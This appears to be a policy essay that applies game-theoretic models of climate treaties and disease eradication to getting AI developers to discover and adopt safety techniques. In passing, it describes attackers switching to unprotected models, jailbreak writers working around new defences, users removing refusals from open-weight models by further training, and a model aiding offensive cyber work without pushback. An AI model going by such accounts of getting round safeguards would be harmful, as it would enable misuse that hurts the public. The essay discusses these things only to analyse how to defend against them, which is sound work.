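Suppose the technology costs 4 for a country that adopts alone, but 0.4 less for every other country that adopts. If the other nine have all adopted, the tenth pays only 0.4 for an extra benefit of 1, so it wants to adopt too. Any country will want to adopt once eight others have. If the cost fell by only 0.2 per adopter, the tenth country would have to pay 2.2 for the same benefit and would refuse. For every country to adopt, the cost must fall far enough as adoption spreads that the last country gains by joining.

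Barrett (2022), in *Getting to Zero*, developed this into a treaty. Countries first decide whether to take part. Those that do then decide together whether to switch to the new technology. They switch only if there are enough of them to pass the tipping point, after which everyone else is better off switching too. Under these rules, every country takes part and switches. One possible application Barrett gives is international shipping, which could switch to ammonia fuel but would need to alter engines, ships and ports.

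Barrett also added a research stage before adoption. Research makes the new technology cheaper, which can lower the tipping point or create one where none existed. He suggests that countries should sometimes fund research mainly for this reason. If the research costs more than it is worth to any single country but less than it is worth to all of them together, they need to share the cost. This case corresponds to a research cost between 40 and 200 in the five-developer game.

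Barrett's argument suggests that AI safety researchers should care about how much their techniques will cost the least willing developer to adopt. In the holdout example, research would remove the need for a side payment if it lowered that developer's adoption cost from 60 to 45 or raised the chance of success from 50% to 65%. The side payment would still be needed if research only lowered the cost for developers that already want the technique.

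### What Hoel and de Zeeuw changed

Barrett's 2006 model has a fixed adoption cost. In *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (2009), Hoel and de Zeeuw made the cost a function $c(M)$ of the countries' total research spending $M$. They assumed that more research makes adoption cheaper, but with diminishing returns. They also changed the order of events, so that countries decide whether to join a coalition before anyone pays for research.

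The important quantity in their model is $\bar{M}$, the amount of research that brings the adoption cost down to 1. At that point adoption is worth it for each country, whatever the others do. With $N$ countries, if $\bar{M}$ is at most $N(N-1)$, there is an equilibrium without a treaty in which every country funds an equal share of the research and adopts.

For example, suppose ten countries need to spend 50 on research to reach this point. Each pays 5 for research and 1 for adoption and gets a benefit of 10, so each gains 4. A country that withholds its 5 leaves the total at 45, the adoption cost stays above 1, nobody adopts, and it gains nothing. So it pays. (It is also an equilibrium for nobody to fund any research, because no country would pay the whole 50 by itself.)

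This equilibrium can be wasteful. Suppose that spending 20 on research would bring the adoption cost down to 1.4. If all ten countries cooperated, each would pay 2 for research and 1.4 for adoption, and gain 6.6 instead of 4. In the equilibrium, they spend 30 more on research only because no country will adopt at a cost of 1.4 without an agreement.

A coalition can improve on this, but only if it is large. With eight members sharing the research cost of 20, each gains $8 - 1.4 - 2.5 = 4.1$, slightly more than the 4 it would gain in the equilibrium without a treaty. If one member left, the remaining seven would each gain less than 3 from the coalition, so they would abandon it and rely on that equilibrium. The country that left would then gain 4 instead of 4.1, so each member has a reason to stay. The two countries outside gain 8 each, so no ninth member joins. If the equilibrium without a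 treaty didn't exist, the alternative to a coalition would be nothing, and the coalition would have only six members.

The coalition in Hoel and de Zeeuw's model is larger because its members have a better alternative to cooperating. A small group isn't worth forming when everyone can do fairly well without it, and each member of a large group knows that leaving would break it up. This result is more hopeful than Barrett's, but it requires research that can make the technology attractive even to a country acting alone. If $\bar{M}$ is greater than $N(N-1)$, the model gives essentially the same result as Barrett's.

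They also need members to keep their promises. A country that could leave after the research is done would often prefer to, since it would avoid the adoption cost and still benefit from everyone else's adoption. If membership is binding, the coalition knows how many adopters it will have before it spends anything. This would solve the discoverer's problem in the five-developer game, because it could count on its 40 if the other four had bound themselves to adopt. But an AI company might reasonably refuse to bind itself to adopting a technique that hasn't been invented yet, at an unknown cost.

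### Adding up or taking the minimum

None of these climate models has a strict best-shot stage followed by a strict weakest-link stage. Research spending adds up across countries, and so do the benefits of adoption. Every country that stops burning coal helps limit climate change, even if others continue.

The minimum rule removes the incentive to free ride that keeps Barrett's coalitions small. In the ten-country example, a country that stays out of the agreement still benefits from what the members do, but under the minimum rule a developer that doesn't adopt gets no benefit from the others' adoption. In Barrett's terms, this is an extreme case of adoption becoming more attractive as others adopt, since adopting is worth nothing until every other developer has done it. But a single developer's refusal also eliminates the whole benefit, whereas a climate agreement loses only a little when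 one small country leaves.

In Rubio's own model, countries in an agreement share all their research with each other, while outsiders get only part of it. A country that leaves has to spend more on its own research to make up for what it has lost. Rubio finds that an agreement among all countries can be stable if climate damage is severe enough and not too much research leaks to outsiders. AI developers could try something similar by sharing safety techniques only with those who promise to use them. But this would keep the techniques from the developer whose weakness endangers everyone, and exclusion would be no loss to a developer that didn't want them anyway.

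Most of these models assume that research will succeed if countries spend enough on it. *Non-cooperative and cooperative climate policies with anticipated breakthrough technology* treats a breakthrough as uncertain but more likely when countries invest more. This is closer to the discovery stage of AI safety, where a well-funded project can fail. The paper finds that countries free ride both by polluting too much and by investing too little in research.

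### When everyone is slightly unsure

Barrett, like Hoel and de Zeeuw, also assumes that players reach the best equilibrium when there are several. This leaves out the doubt that stopped discovery in the five-developer game. Narita and Wagner, in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies*, show that Barrett's exception has a drawback. When a technology becomes more attractive as others adopt it, each country has more reason to worry about whether the others will. They find that for some technologies the outcome depends entirely on countries' expectations.

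*The Global Climate Game* (Heijmans, 2022) predicts what players will do when each has slightly different information about how valuable the technology is. A player with very discouraging information won't adopt, whatever the others do. A player with slightly less discouraging information knows that some others may have seen worse, and so hesitates too. This gives players with slightly more encouraging information a reason to hesitate, and so on. The same reasoning runs in the opposite direction, starting from players with very encouraging information. Heijmans shows that the two chains meet at a single point, and that just below it nobody adopts, even though everyone would be better off if they all did.

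In games of this kind, players close to that point act as if every possible number of other adopters were equally likely. With five developers, zero to four others could adopt, so each developer would give a one-in-five chance to all four others adopting. Adoption would then be worth $0.2 \times 50 - 10 = 0$, so each would break even. If the adoption cost were 11, all five would refuse, although each would gain 39 if they all adopted. This reasoning can lead players to adopt only if there is some chance that adoption is worthwhile even when nobody else adopts. The prediction assumes perfectly logical players who can follow a long chain of reasoning about each other's reasoning. Real companies may well be more trusting, especially if they can talk to each other.

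Heijmans proposes a subsidy that depends on what the other players do. In the five-developer game, a government could promise to pay 11 to any developer that adopts if at least one other developer does not. Adopting would then bring a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 10 if another developer refuses, and a gain of 40 if none do. Adopting is better than refusing in both cases, so all five adopt and the government never has to pay. *Architectural innovation* (2012) describes a similar use of insurance. If adopters can cheaply insure themselves against being left alone with a new technology, adopting with insurance is better than not adopting. But once everyone will adopt, the insurance is a waste of money, so in principle nobody buys it.

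The promise costs nothing only if doubt is the sole obstacle. A developer with an adoption cost of 60 would still lose 10 by joining the others, so it would refuse, and the government would owe 11 to each of the other four. If each of the discoverer's four competitors had a 10% chance of failing to adopt for reasons no promise could fix, the government would have to pay about a third of the time. The discoverer would still expect only 26.6, less than the 30 it needs for the research. To persuade it to search, the government would have to promise it about 21, enough to cover its adoption cost and part of its research bill.

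## Where the two-stage description fits AI and where it does not

In the five-developer game, one developer's refusal removed the benefit for everyone. Whether the same is true of real AI risks depends on how the harm occurs.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) distinguishes misuse from accidents. Misuse occurs when someone uses a model for a purpose its developer doesn't want, such as building a bioweapon. In an accident, the model does something nobody intended, perhaps because it has a goal no person would have given it.

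### Attackers can choose their model

Suppose five equally capable models each attract a fifth of all would-be attackers, and a safeguard stops nine in ten attacks on any model that has it. If all five developers adopt it, successful attacks fall by 90%. If only four do, successful attacks fall by 72% when all attackers stick with their usual model, by 36% when half of those facing the safeguard switch to the unprotected model, and not at all when they all switch.

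The minimum rule fits best for the attackers who could do the most damage. Someone prepared to spend months planning a chemical attack will surely spend an afternoon trying other models after one refuses, whereas someone acting on impulse might give up.

The weakest-link description applies only to models capable enough for the attack in question. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 helped the testers develop software exploits and carry out offensive cyber operations without any pushback, but it performed far worse than the leading US models. Its lack of safeguards makes no difference to an attacker who needs the hardest exploits, because it can't produce them, but it may be the weakest link for easier attacks.

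### Accident risks nearly add up

Accidents don't involve an attacker who can move to another model. Suppose each of the five developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident, independently of the others, and a technique cuts this to 0.2%. The world avoids catastrophe only if all five developers do, so with $k$ adopters the total risk is

$$R(k) = 1 - 0.998^k \times 0.98^{5-k}$$

| Developers that adopt | Total risk | Reduction from the latest adopter (percentage points) |
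|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | |
| 1 | 7.9% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 1.8 |

Four adopters achieve about four fifths of the risk reduction that all five could achieve, whereas under a strict weakest-link rule they would achieve none. The holdout does not cancel the others' reduction, but it accounts for roughly 70% of the remaining risk.

This also changes the developers' incentives. Suppose in the five-developer game each adopter provides a fifth of the benefit, so that everyone gains 20 for each developer using a technique that works. With a 50% chance of success, each adoption is worth 10 on average to every developer. If adopting costs 8, each developer adopts whatever it expects the others to do. The discoverer expects $50 - 8 = 42$, well above the research cost of 30. Even if one of the others refused, the discoverer would expect 32 and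 still do the research.

If adopting costs 12, however, nobody adopts. Each developer would lose 2 by adopting, no matter how many others did, although each would gain 38 if they all adopted. Under the minimum rule, developers who trusted each other would still adopt at this cost, but here trust doesn't help, because each developer does better by free riding on the others. A subsidy of slightly more than 2 for adopting, or a fine of the same size for refusing, would solve the problem.

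So a single holdout does less damage when the danger is accidents, but developers have more reason to hold out. Governments worried about misuse need to get the last developer to adopt safety measures and convince the others that it will keep using them. For accidents, governments can get most of the benefit without the last developer, but promises among companies may achieve very little.

### When the same flaw affects everyone

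The accident figures depend on the developers failing independently. But Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that several AIs might all contain the same flaw if they are slight modifications of the same template. Sharing code and algorithms makes this more likely because laboratories build on each other's work instead of inventing their own.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the accident risk comes from one training method that every developer uses, so that if it goes wrong, it goes wrong for all of them. Suppose also that the technique prevents the catastrophe in nine cases out of ten. The chance of at least one catastrophe when nobody adopts is then 2%, instead of 9.6%. If four developers adopt, it is still 2%, because the fifth fails in the same cases as before. The risk falls to 0.2% only when the fifth adopts too.

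The minimum rule applies here too, even without an attacker. Real accident risks probably lie between the two cases, since developers share many methods but train different models on different data. Partial adoption achieves less when their systems are more alike.

### Weak holdouts, strong holdouts and defenders

The holdout may not be a typical developer. If it has a weaker model with only a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the technique would also cut that chance by nine tenths, the other four developers achieve 94% of the possible risk reduction without the holdout. If the holdout is a leading developer, they achieve a smaller share.

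Refusing could even help a holdout take the lead. Bostrom points out that developers in a close race are reluctant to accept a safety mechanism that makes their AI slower or less capable, because they may fall behind a developer that doesn't accept it. If the holdout wins customers from the other four and its own risk doubles to 4%, the total risk is 4.8%, and the four adopters have achieved only 56% of the possible reduction in risk.

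Well-protected AI systems might also help contain dangerous ones. If the four adopters' models could prevent half the catastrophes the holdout would otherwise cause, the total risk would fall from 2.8% to 1.8%. Companies could also use these models to guard against misuse, for example by finding and fixing weaknesses in their software before an attacker exploits them.

Bostrom was sceptical of relying on this, because having many AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will act in people's interests, just as having many competing humans did little for other hominid species. He also warned that attack may be much easier than defence in some fields. For example, engineering a destructive microorganism might become cheap while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. In a world with many independent actors, somebody would then probably release one, perhaps by accident.

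Defence has since become a larger part of the research agenda. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a separate research area because efforts to prevent harm were proving insufficient. It recommends research on faster software repairs and on screening orders for synthetic DNA, among other things. It also reports that new models abruptly increased the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. That helps defenders if they find the weaknesses first and can fix them in time. It is much harder to see how a protected AI system could quickly repair a population's vulnerability to a new disease.

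### Open weights create more holdouts

Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the developer can no longer monitor or ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies, or withdraw the model. Users can often remove built-in refusals with further training. So a developer that has adopted every known safety technique might still create thousands of potential holdouts by releasing one model.

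Bostrom argued that a large enough pool of developers near the frontier would include at least one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of being willing, the chance of at least one is 23% among five developers and 92% among fifty. Running a downloaded model is much easier than training one, so the pool of people who could run a model without safeguards is far larger than the pool of developers Bostrom had in mind.

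For misuse, one such person is enough, and that person can be the attacker. For accidents, the number of users also matters. Suppose a thousand people or companies run a powerful open-weight model without safeguards, and each has an independent 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each is 200 times less likely to cause one than an unprotected developer in the earlier example, but together they create a 9.5% risk, about the same as all five unprotected developers combined. No one knows whether 0.01% is realistic for any present or future model.

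Open-weight models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared them on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, it got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

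Other estimates vary with the capability measured and the method used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026. In October 2026, a newer analysis on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Bengio and colleagues give a range of three to twelve months across capabilities.

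If these gaps persist, even perfect adoption by the leading closed developers would keep a dangerous capability away from attackers for less than a year. AISI describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare using closed models, which are still ahead. It also cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models made in April 2026. Once open-weight models do catch up, price won't deter many attackers. On tasks that both models solved every time, the closed model Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

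Open weights help in the discovery stage because some safety research requires access to them. Bostrom thought that outsiders might contribute more to safety than to capability. A developer gets plenty of objective feedback about what its AI can do, but can more easily fool itself about whether the AI is safe. Outsiders may also care more about the public benefit. Releasing a model's weights can therefore make a safety technique easier to discover, though it can also make it harder to get everyone to use that technique.

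### One discovery may not be enough

The discovery stage is a best-shot good only if other developers can use what the best team finds. Bostrom considered the possibility that a method for controlling an advanced AI depends on the details of that AI. In that case, developers might need another six months to design, build and test the controls after finishing the rest of the system. In a close race, a team that took those six months could lose its lead to a less careful one.

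Adoption becomes more expensive and more fragile if developers have to refit a technique to their own models. In the original five-developer game, suppose that each of the other four developers has to spend 15 on refitting, on top of the usual adoption cost of 10. Research and refitting then cost a total of 90, up from 30. Each of the four will adopt only if it thinks each of the others is at least 84% likely to do so, compared with 67% before. Even a single company can face a related problem if a technique doesn't transfer well to its larger models.

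Safety may also require several discoveries. In the earlier example, five projects with a 30% chance each were 83% likely to find the one technique needed. Now suppose safety needs three different techniques, and two of the same five projects work on the first, two on the second and one on the third. The chance of finding all three is only 8%. Only the best result for each technique counts, but because all three are needed, the least successful search determines the outcome. Extra researchers add little if they all choose the most popular problem.

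Even where one technique offers some protection, developers may want several so that one can catch what another misses. Two techniques that each fail 10% of the time will both fail only 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they fail in the same situations. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that shared failures are a serious possibility. It finds that easily implemented techniques, such as training a model on human or AI ratings of its answers, share almost all their failure modes. Some proposals avoid these problems in theory, but they would be much more expensive or reduce performance much more.

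A second discovery is valuable if it fails in different circumstances from the first, even if it is less effective by itself. Under a strict maximum rule, where only the most effective discovery counts, it would be worth nothing. Arce and Sandler's better-shot goods, where smaller contributions still add something, describe this research more accurately.

### When adopting a technique does harm

The two-stage description assumes that more adoption is better. Guest and colleagues describe two situations where it might not be.

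They call the first the "dangerous valley". Suppose a developer would gain 10 by releasing a model and lose 100 in a catastrophe, while society as a whole would gain 20 and lose 1,000. The developer will release the model if the risk is below 10%, but society benefits only if it is below 2%. At a risk of 30%, the developer doesn't release the model and no one is harmed. A technique that cuts the risk to 5% makes release worthwhile for the developer, but society loses 30 on average. Society would be better off if nobody had discovered the technique, unless researchers could improve it enough to bring the risk below 2%.

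This is an example of risk compensation, which means taking more risk elsewhere because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous. In the accident calculation above, adopters' risk fell from 2% to 0.2% because they otherwise behaved as before. If they responded by releasing systems ten times as dangerous, their risk would return to 2%.

In the other situation, the developer itself wants to do harm. A technique that makes a model follow its developer's intentions more reliably can reduce accidents and stop outsiders from misusing the model. But it would also help a totalitarian government run more effective mass surveillance. It may be better if such a developer never gets a powerful model.

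### Reasons to keep a discovery secret

A discoverer that cares only about preventing catastrophe has good reason to share its technique. When attackers can switch models, a technique that only its discoverer uses may protect nobody from misuse. In the independent accident example, keeping the technique secret leaves the total risk at 7.9%, while sharing it could reduce the risk to 1.0%. Publication also benefits the company that allows it because, as Bostrom notes, researchers like to build a reputation by publishing and are easier to hire if they can.

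Bostrom concluded that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. That condition is hard to meet if, as Blomquist and colleagues warned, safety research also helps people build more powerful models. Guest and colleagues cite as an example a method that lets models handle longer texts. Its developers said it would have been impossible without inspiration from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained model is doing internally.

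Guest and colleagues suggest that developers could sometimes share such findings only with people working on safeguards, but they think this will often be the wrong choice because it makes the findings harder for other researchers to check and build on. They also suspect that these accidental contributions to capability are fairly small, given how many people are trying to improve capability on purpose. This seems plausible, but one example isn't enough to show how often safety research speeds up dangerous work.

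Governments may have stronger reasons for secrecy than researchers. Blomquist and colleagues expect leading AI powers to resist sharing safety advances they see as a strategic advantage. They suggest first separating out the work that reveals little about how to build a better model, such as shutdown mechanisms, testing procedures and tools for detecting harmful content. Methods for getting a highly capable model to pursue the right goals are harder to separate.

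Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider the risks to a country of cooperating with a rival on AI safety research. The research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than the country itself. It could expose secrets, since studying how AI might attack a power grid could mean explaining how the grid works. The rival could also hide a backdoor in software the two develop together.

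Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation is least difficult on methods for verifying claims about AI systems and on shared protocols for good practice. Both would help mainly with adoption, since protocols would show developers what to do and verification would let others check whether they had done it. The paper doesn't assess whether rivals could safely share the techniques that make models safer. Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic about safety research in general. They say that parties can often share much of it while losing little or no competitive advantage, but they make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which could include some of the most useful techniques.

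Rivals have shared a safety technology before. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons. Similarly, a company can explain how an external filter checks an AI model's inputs and outputs without revealing how it trained the model. A safety technique that changes the whole training process would be much harder to share without revealing those details.

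## Smallpox eradication as a precedent

The smallpox vaccine is the best-known case of a discovery that could protect everyone only once it had reached every country. The disease killed nearly a third of the people who caught its more severe form, and left many survivors scarred or blind. In 1966, well over a century after the first vaccine, there were still 10 to 15 million cases, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. By 1977, the eradication campaign had stopped the virus from spreading.

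### From Jenner to the forked needle

In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner infected a boy with cowpox, a milder related disease, and found that the boy could no longer catch smallpox. He announced the method in 1798 and later claimed that it could eradicate smallpox. But for 150 years health workers had no vaccine that factories could reliably make in large quantities and that would keep without refrigeration. A freeze-dried version solved both problems in the early 1950s.

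In the 1960s, a two-pronged needle let health workers vaccinate four times as many people with each vial, because each vaccination used less vaccine. A thousand needles cost $5, and each one could be boiled or flamed and reused hundreds of times. A villager could learn to use the needle in 15 minutes.

The needle and freeze-drying mattered most in places with few doctors and refrigerators, where smallpox was also most likely to survive. This fits Barrett's argument that research on climate technology is especially valuable when it makes the technology cheap enough for countries that would not otherwise adopt it. Anthropic's second, cheaper filter design is a similar advance.

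### Two decades of adoption

In 1953 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), rejected smallpox as a target for eradication. Five years later the Soviet delegate, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a ten-year campaign and promised 25 million doses of vaccine. According to Paxton's *Pox vobiscum*, the United States and its allies opposed the plan because they had already invested heavily in eradicating malaria. The Assembly nevertheless passed the proposal in 1959. A WHO report had suggested that countries could eradicate smallpox in four to five years by vaccinating 80% of people in the affected areas.

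The resolution came with very little money. Vaccinating the 977 million people in those areas would have cost about $98 million, at ten cents each, but WHO spent only about $0.5 million a year on smallpox in the early 1960s. For several years, its headquarters had one medical officer and one secretary working full-time on the disease. WHO expected governments to run their own campaigns with donated vaccine, and India's campaign struggled in 1963 when too few donations arrived.

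Information was just as scarce. Countries reported only about one case in a hundred, so those making progress couldn't prove it to potential donors. Some Indian districts reached 90% vaccination coverage and still had outbreaks. Vaccinators met their quotas by vaccinating the same schoolchildren repeatedly, and missed children who weren't in school. The virus survived in remote villages and slums, and among travelling workers.

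American support came about partly by chance. President Lyndon Johnson wanted an initiative to mark International Cooperation Year in 1965, and the favoured proposal was a programme against both measles and smallpox in western and central Africa. D. A. Henderson, an American official who later led WHO's smallpox campaign, doubted that poor countries could keep paying for measles vaccine, which cost over $1 a dose. An alternative plan for smallpox alone started the discussions that eventually led the United States to back a global effort.

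WHO began its intensified programme in January 1967 with a budget of $2.4 million, or about $50,000 for each country that needed help. Barrett notes in *Global Disease Eradication* that the World Health Assembly had approved the budget by only two votes.

The programme also switched to surveillance and containment, in which teams searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated everyone nearby. This suited smallpox because the rash was easy to recognise and most people were already ill enough to stay in bed by the time they became infectious. Within two years, 17 of the 21 countries in western and central Africa were free of the disease, despite their poverty. So even during the adoption stage, the programme discovered that a country did not have to vaccinate nearly everyone if it could find outbreaks quickly.

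Smallpox could still return to countries that had eliminated it. Refugees brought it back to Bangladesh after a civil war, and it spread back into Botswana from South Africa. War in Ethiopia spread it to Somalia, where the last natural case occurred in October 1977. Health workers kept searching for cases for another two years before the World Health Assembly declared in May 1980 that smallpox no longer existed in nature.

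### Whether the last country will finish the job

Barrett's model of eradication starts from $R_0$, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a share $p$ of the population is immune, each case leads to only $(1-p)R_0$ more. The disease dies out when this number falls below one, so the critical share is

$$p_c = 1 - \frac{1}{R_0}$$

For polio, $R_0$ is about 6, so a country needs to immunise at least five sixths of its people. For measles it can be more than twice as high, which means immunising about 92% or more. Smallpox had an especially low $R_0$. The formula assumes that the vaccine always works and that people mix evenly. In practice people don't mix evenly, as India's outbreaks in well-vaccinated districts showed.

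With $N$ countries, eradication requires

$$\min(p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N) \ge p_c$$

The minimum rule therefore applies between countries but not between people. A country can eliminate polio with a sixth of its people unvaccinated, but the world can't eradicate it until every country has eliminated it. Similarly, a single unprotected AI model is enough to allow misuse if attackers can switch to it.

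Below the threshold, vaccination is an ordinary public good, subject to free riding. When one country vaccinates more, its neighbours import fewer infections and have less reason to vaccinate. This changes only when every other country has eliminated the disease, because the last country can then eradicate it and stop vaccinating for good.

Suppose a disease remains in only one country, where illness and vaccination cost $3 million a year, and eliminating it would cost $60 million once. If the country discounts future savings by 3% a year, saving $3 million every year is worth $100 million today, so it eliminates the disease. It might not have done so before other countries did, because it would have had to keep vaccinating in case travellers brought the virus back. Barrett calls this a coordination game. Each country needs only to be confident that the others will eliminate the disease too.

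If the disease instead costs the last country only $1 million a year, ending it is worth $33 million to that country. That is less than the $60 million cost, so the country refuses, even if the rest of the world would gain billions. Barrett calls this a prisoners' dilemma, and confidence in the other countries does not solve it. Somebody has to force the last country or pay it, and WHO cannot force anyone. In the polio campaign, WHO has tried publicly naming the countries and provinces that fall behind.

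### Why such a good investment nearly failed

Smallpox fit neither of the difficult cases. Most rich countries had already eliminated it. Many poor countries, including India, had tried and failed because they lacked technical and managerial expertise (Barrett 2004, *Eradication versus control*). They needed help more than persuasion, and the countries that could help stood to gain a great deal.

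International donors provided $98 million for smallpox eradication, and the countries where the disease was still spreading provided $200 million. Barrett estimates that eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, those savings are worth $45 billion, or 450 times the international contribution. He had earlier estimated the ratio at 90 to 1. The 450 to 1 ratio leaves out the affected countries' own spending because Barrett counts only the extra cost of going beyond ordinary disease control. Including their $200 million reduces the ratio to about 150 to 1.

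The United States alone saved about $150 million a year because it could stop vaccinating. Those savings were worth about $5 billion, fifty times what the United States would have spent if it had paid the whole international bill. Yet during the first seven years of the programme, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. The United States gave more than any other country, but the programme met its needs only after others, especially Sweden, helped.

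Barrett suggests two reasons. First, the United States may have hoped that others would pay, and may also have felt that countries sharing the benefit should share the cost. Second, the gains within each country were large but spread so thinly that nobody had much reason to lobby for them. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* quotes the WHO team as saying that success "was never a certainty", even in the years just before the last cases.

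*The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) concludes that theory gave no reason to expect free riding in smallpox eradication, but that the campaign "very nearly failed". Governments did worse than the equilibrium predicted, whereas students in the volunteer experiments did better. A government might likewise wait for somebody else to fund an AI safety technique, even if it would gain fifty times what it spent.

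### Polio, still unfinished

The World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate polio in 1988. This campaign was much better funded than the smallpox campaign, partly because Rotary International and other foundations gave money and pressed governments to give more. It cut the number of countries where the wild virus circulates permanently from 125 to two, Afghanistan and Pakistan. In 2004 Barrett reported that WHO expected to reach zero cases in about 2005.

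By late October 2026 Afghanistan had confirmed 42 polio cases that year, compared with 21 in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan health authorities blamed the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan. Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026) reports that Pakistan had 12 cases by early December, down from 31 in 2025. But the two countries together had at least 54 cases, slightly more than the 52 they had the year before.

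Pakistan's government clearly wants to finish eradicating polio. It planned to send more than 400,000 workers to vaccinate 45 million children during one week in December, at the same time as a campaign in Afghanistan, according to Arab News' *Pakistan to launch last nationwide polio vaccination campaign of this year* (2026). The obstacle is a small number of districts where fighting keeps vaccinators away, or where militants and some clerics claim that the vaccine causes infertility. IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) reports that in three days in early November, gunmen in the northwest kidnapped five polio workers and killed two police officers who were on their way to guard a vaccination team.

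In Barrett's model the players are countries, but here the weakest link is a district that its own government can't fully control. AI could have the same problem, because a government might sign an agreement on safeguards but be unable to enforce it against everyone running an open-weight model.

Local refusals can also discourage funders. In 2004, leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano halted polio vaccination because of false rumours about the vaccine. The European Union then declined to pay for Nigeria's national campaign because it believed the money would be wasted, and polio spread to nine countries that had been free of it. The donor's doubts about adoption stopped it from funding adoption, rather than research as in the five-developer game.

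Setbacks like these led some experts to suggest controlling polio instead of eradicating it. *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis (2007)* argued against this, using a model of the parts of India where the virus was still spreading to show the importance of maintaining and increasing vaccination there. India has since eliminated the wild virus, so persistence can work even where elimination is very difficult.

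Costs would continue for a time even after cases fell to zero. The cheap oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus that occasionally regains the ability to paralyse. *Economic considerations for the eradication endgame* (2013) points out that any country that keeps using it will endanger countries that have stopped vaccinating. The world therefore needs every country to start using the vaccine and later to give it up.

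### How well the comparison fits AI

Smallpox eradication is an unusually favorable precedent. Earlier campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had all failed. The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* describes a later campaign that succeeded against rinderpest, a cattle disease, but successes are still very few. The smallpox campaign also had several advantages that AI safety mostly lacks.

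A country that vaccinates its population protects itself even if its neighbours do nothing, so many countries eliminated smallpox without any agreement, including China, which wasn't then a member of WHO. An AI developer also gets some private benefit from safety techniques, such as fewer embarrassing accidents, but it would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Its decision is therefore more likely to resemble Barrett's prisoners' dilemma than India's position in the 1960s.

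Some AI holdouts may still be like India. A small company releasing a capable model may not have the staff to build good safeguards. Shared tools and technical help could achieve a lot there, but they would achieve much less at a company that has the staff and prefers to use them on something else.

It was also easy to see whether vaccination was working. Smallpox patients developed a distinctive rash, so a country that was looking for cases would find out within weeks if its vaccination had lapsed. Polio is harder to track because many infected people have no symptoms, and one strain circulated undetected in Sudan for more than three years. It is even harder to tell whether AI developers are using a safety technique when the catastrophes it prevents are rare. In the earlier accident example, even a developer without the technique would probably avoid a catastrophe, so years without one would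 be almost no evidence of which developers were using it.

Another difference is that AI developers who adopt a safeguard can lose customers to rivals that don't. A country didn't lose customers by vaccinating its children, or gain any when its neighbours failed to vaccinate theirs. That helps explain how the United States and the Soviet Union could both support the campaign during the Cold War.

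The smallpox virus did not evolve resistance to the vaccine, but people who write jailbreaks read about new defences and look for ways around them. In this respect AI misuse is more like malaria, where mosquitoes can become resistant to insecticides and the parasite to drugs. WHO's malaria campaign relied mainly on spraying houses with one insecticide, DDT, and failed after spending more than $2 billion.

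Finally, eradication ended the need for vaccination. In 1968 the United States spent $92.8 million on smallpox vaccinations, and nine people died of complications. Barrett argues that this saving makes eradication attractive to rich countries. It also means that holding a disease at a very low level forever is never the best policy if eradication is feasible, since a little more effort would remove the need for further control. AI safeguards offer no such saving, because developers have to keep running and updating them for as long as people use the models.

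Barrett notes that rich countries had little selfish reason to pay for measles control abroad, because eliminating measles at home already protected them. AI misuse gives them a stronger reason to help, since a country with careful developers can still suffer an attack planned with a foreign model. But they would have to help indefinitely. If the world had needed to spend $100 million every year, instead of once, to save $1.35 billion a year, smallpox eradication would have returned 13.5 times its cost instead of 450 times. That would still have been an excellent investment, but donors would have had to keep funding it forever, and they nearly let the actual ten-year campaign run out of money.

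## What adopting a safety technique costs

Running safeguards costs money for as long as people use a model. The developer also has to build and test them, and they may delay the model's release or make it worse at some tasks. The five-developer game combined all of this into one arbitrary number, $c_i$. Researchers have measured parts of it for real techniques, and their results range from almost nothing to a severe loss of ability.

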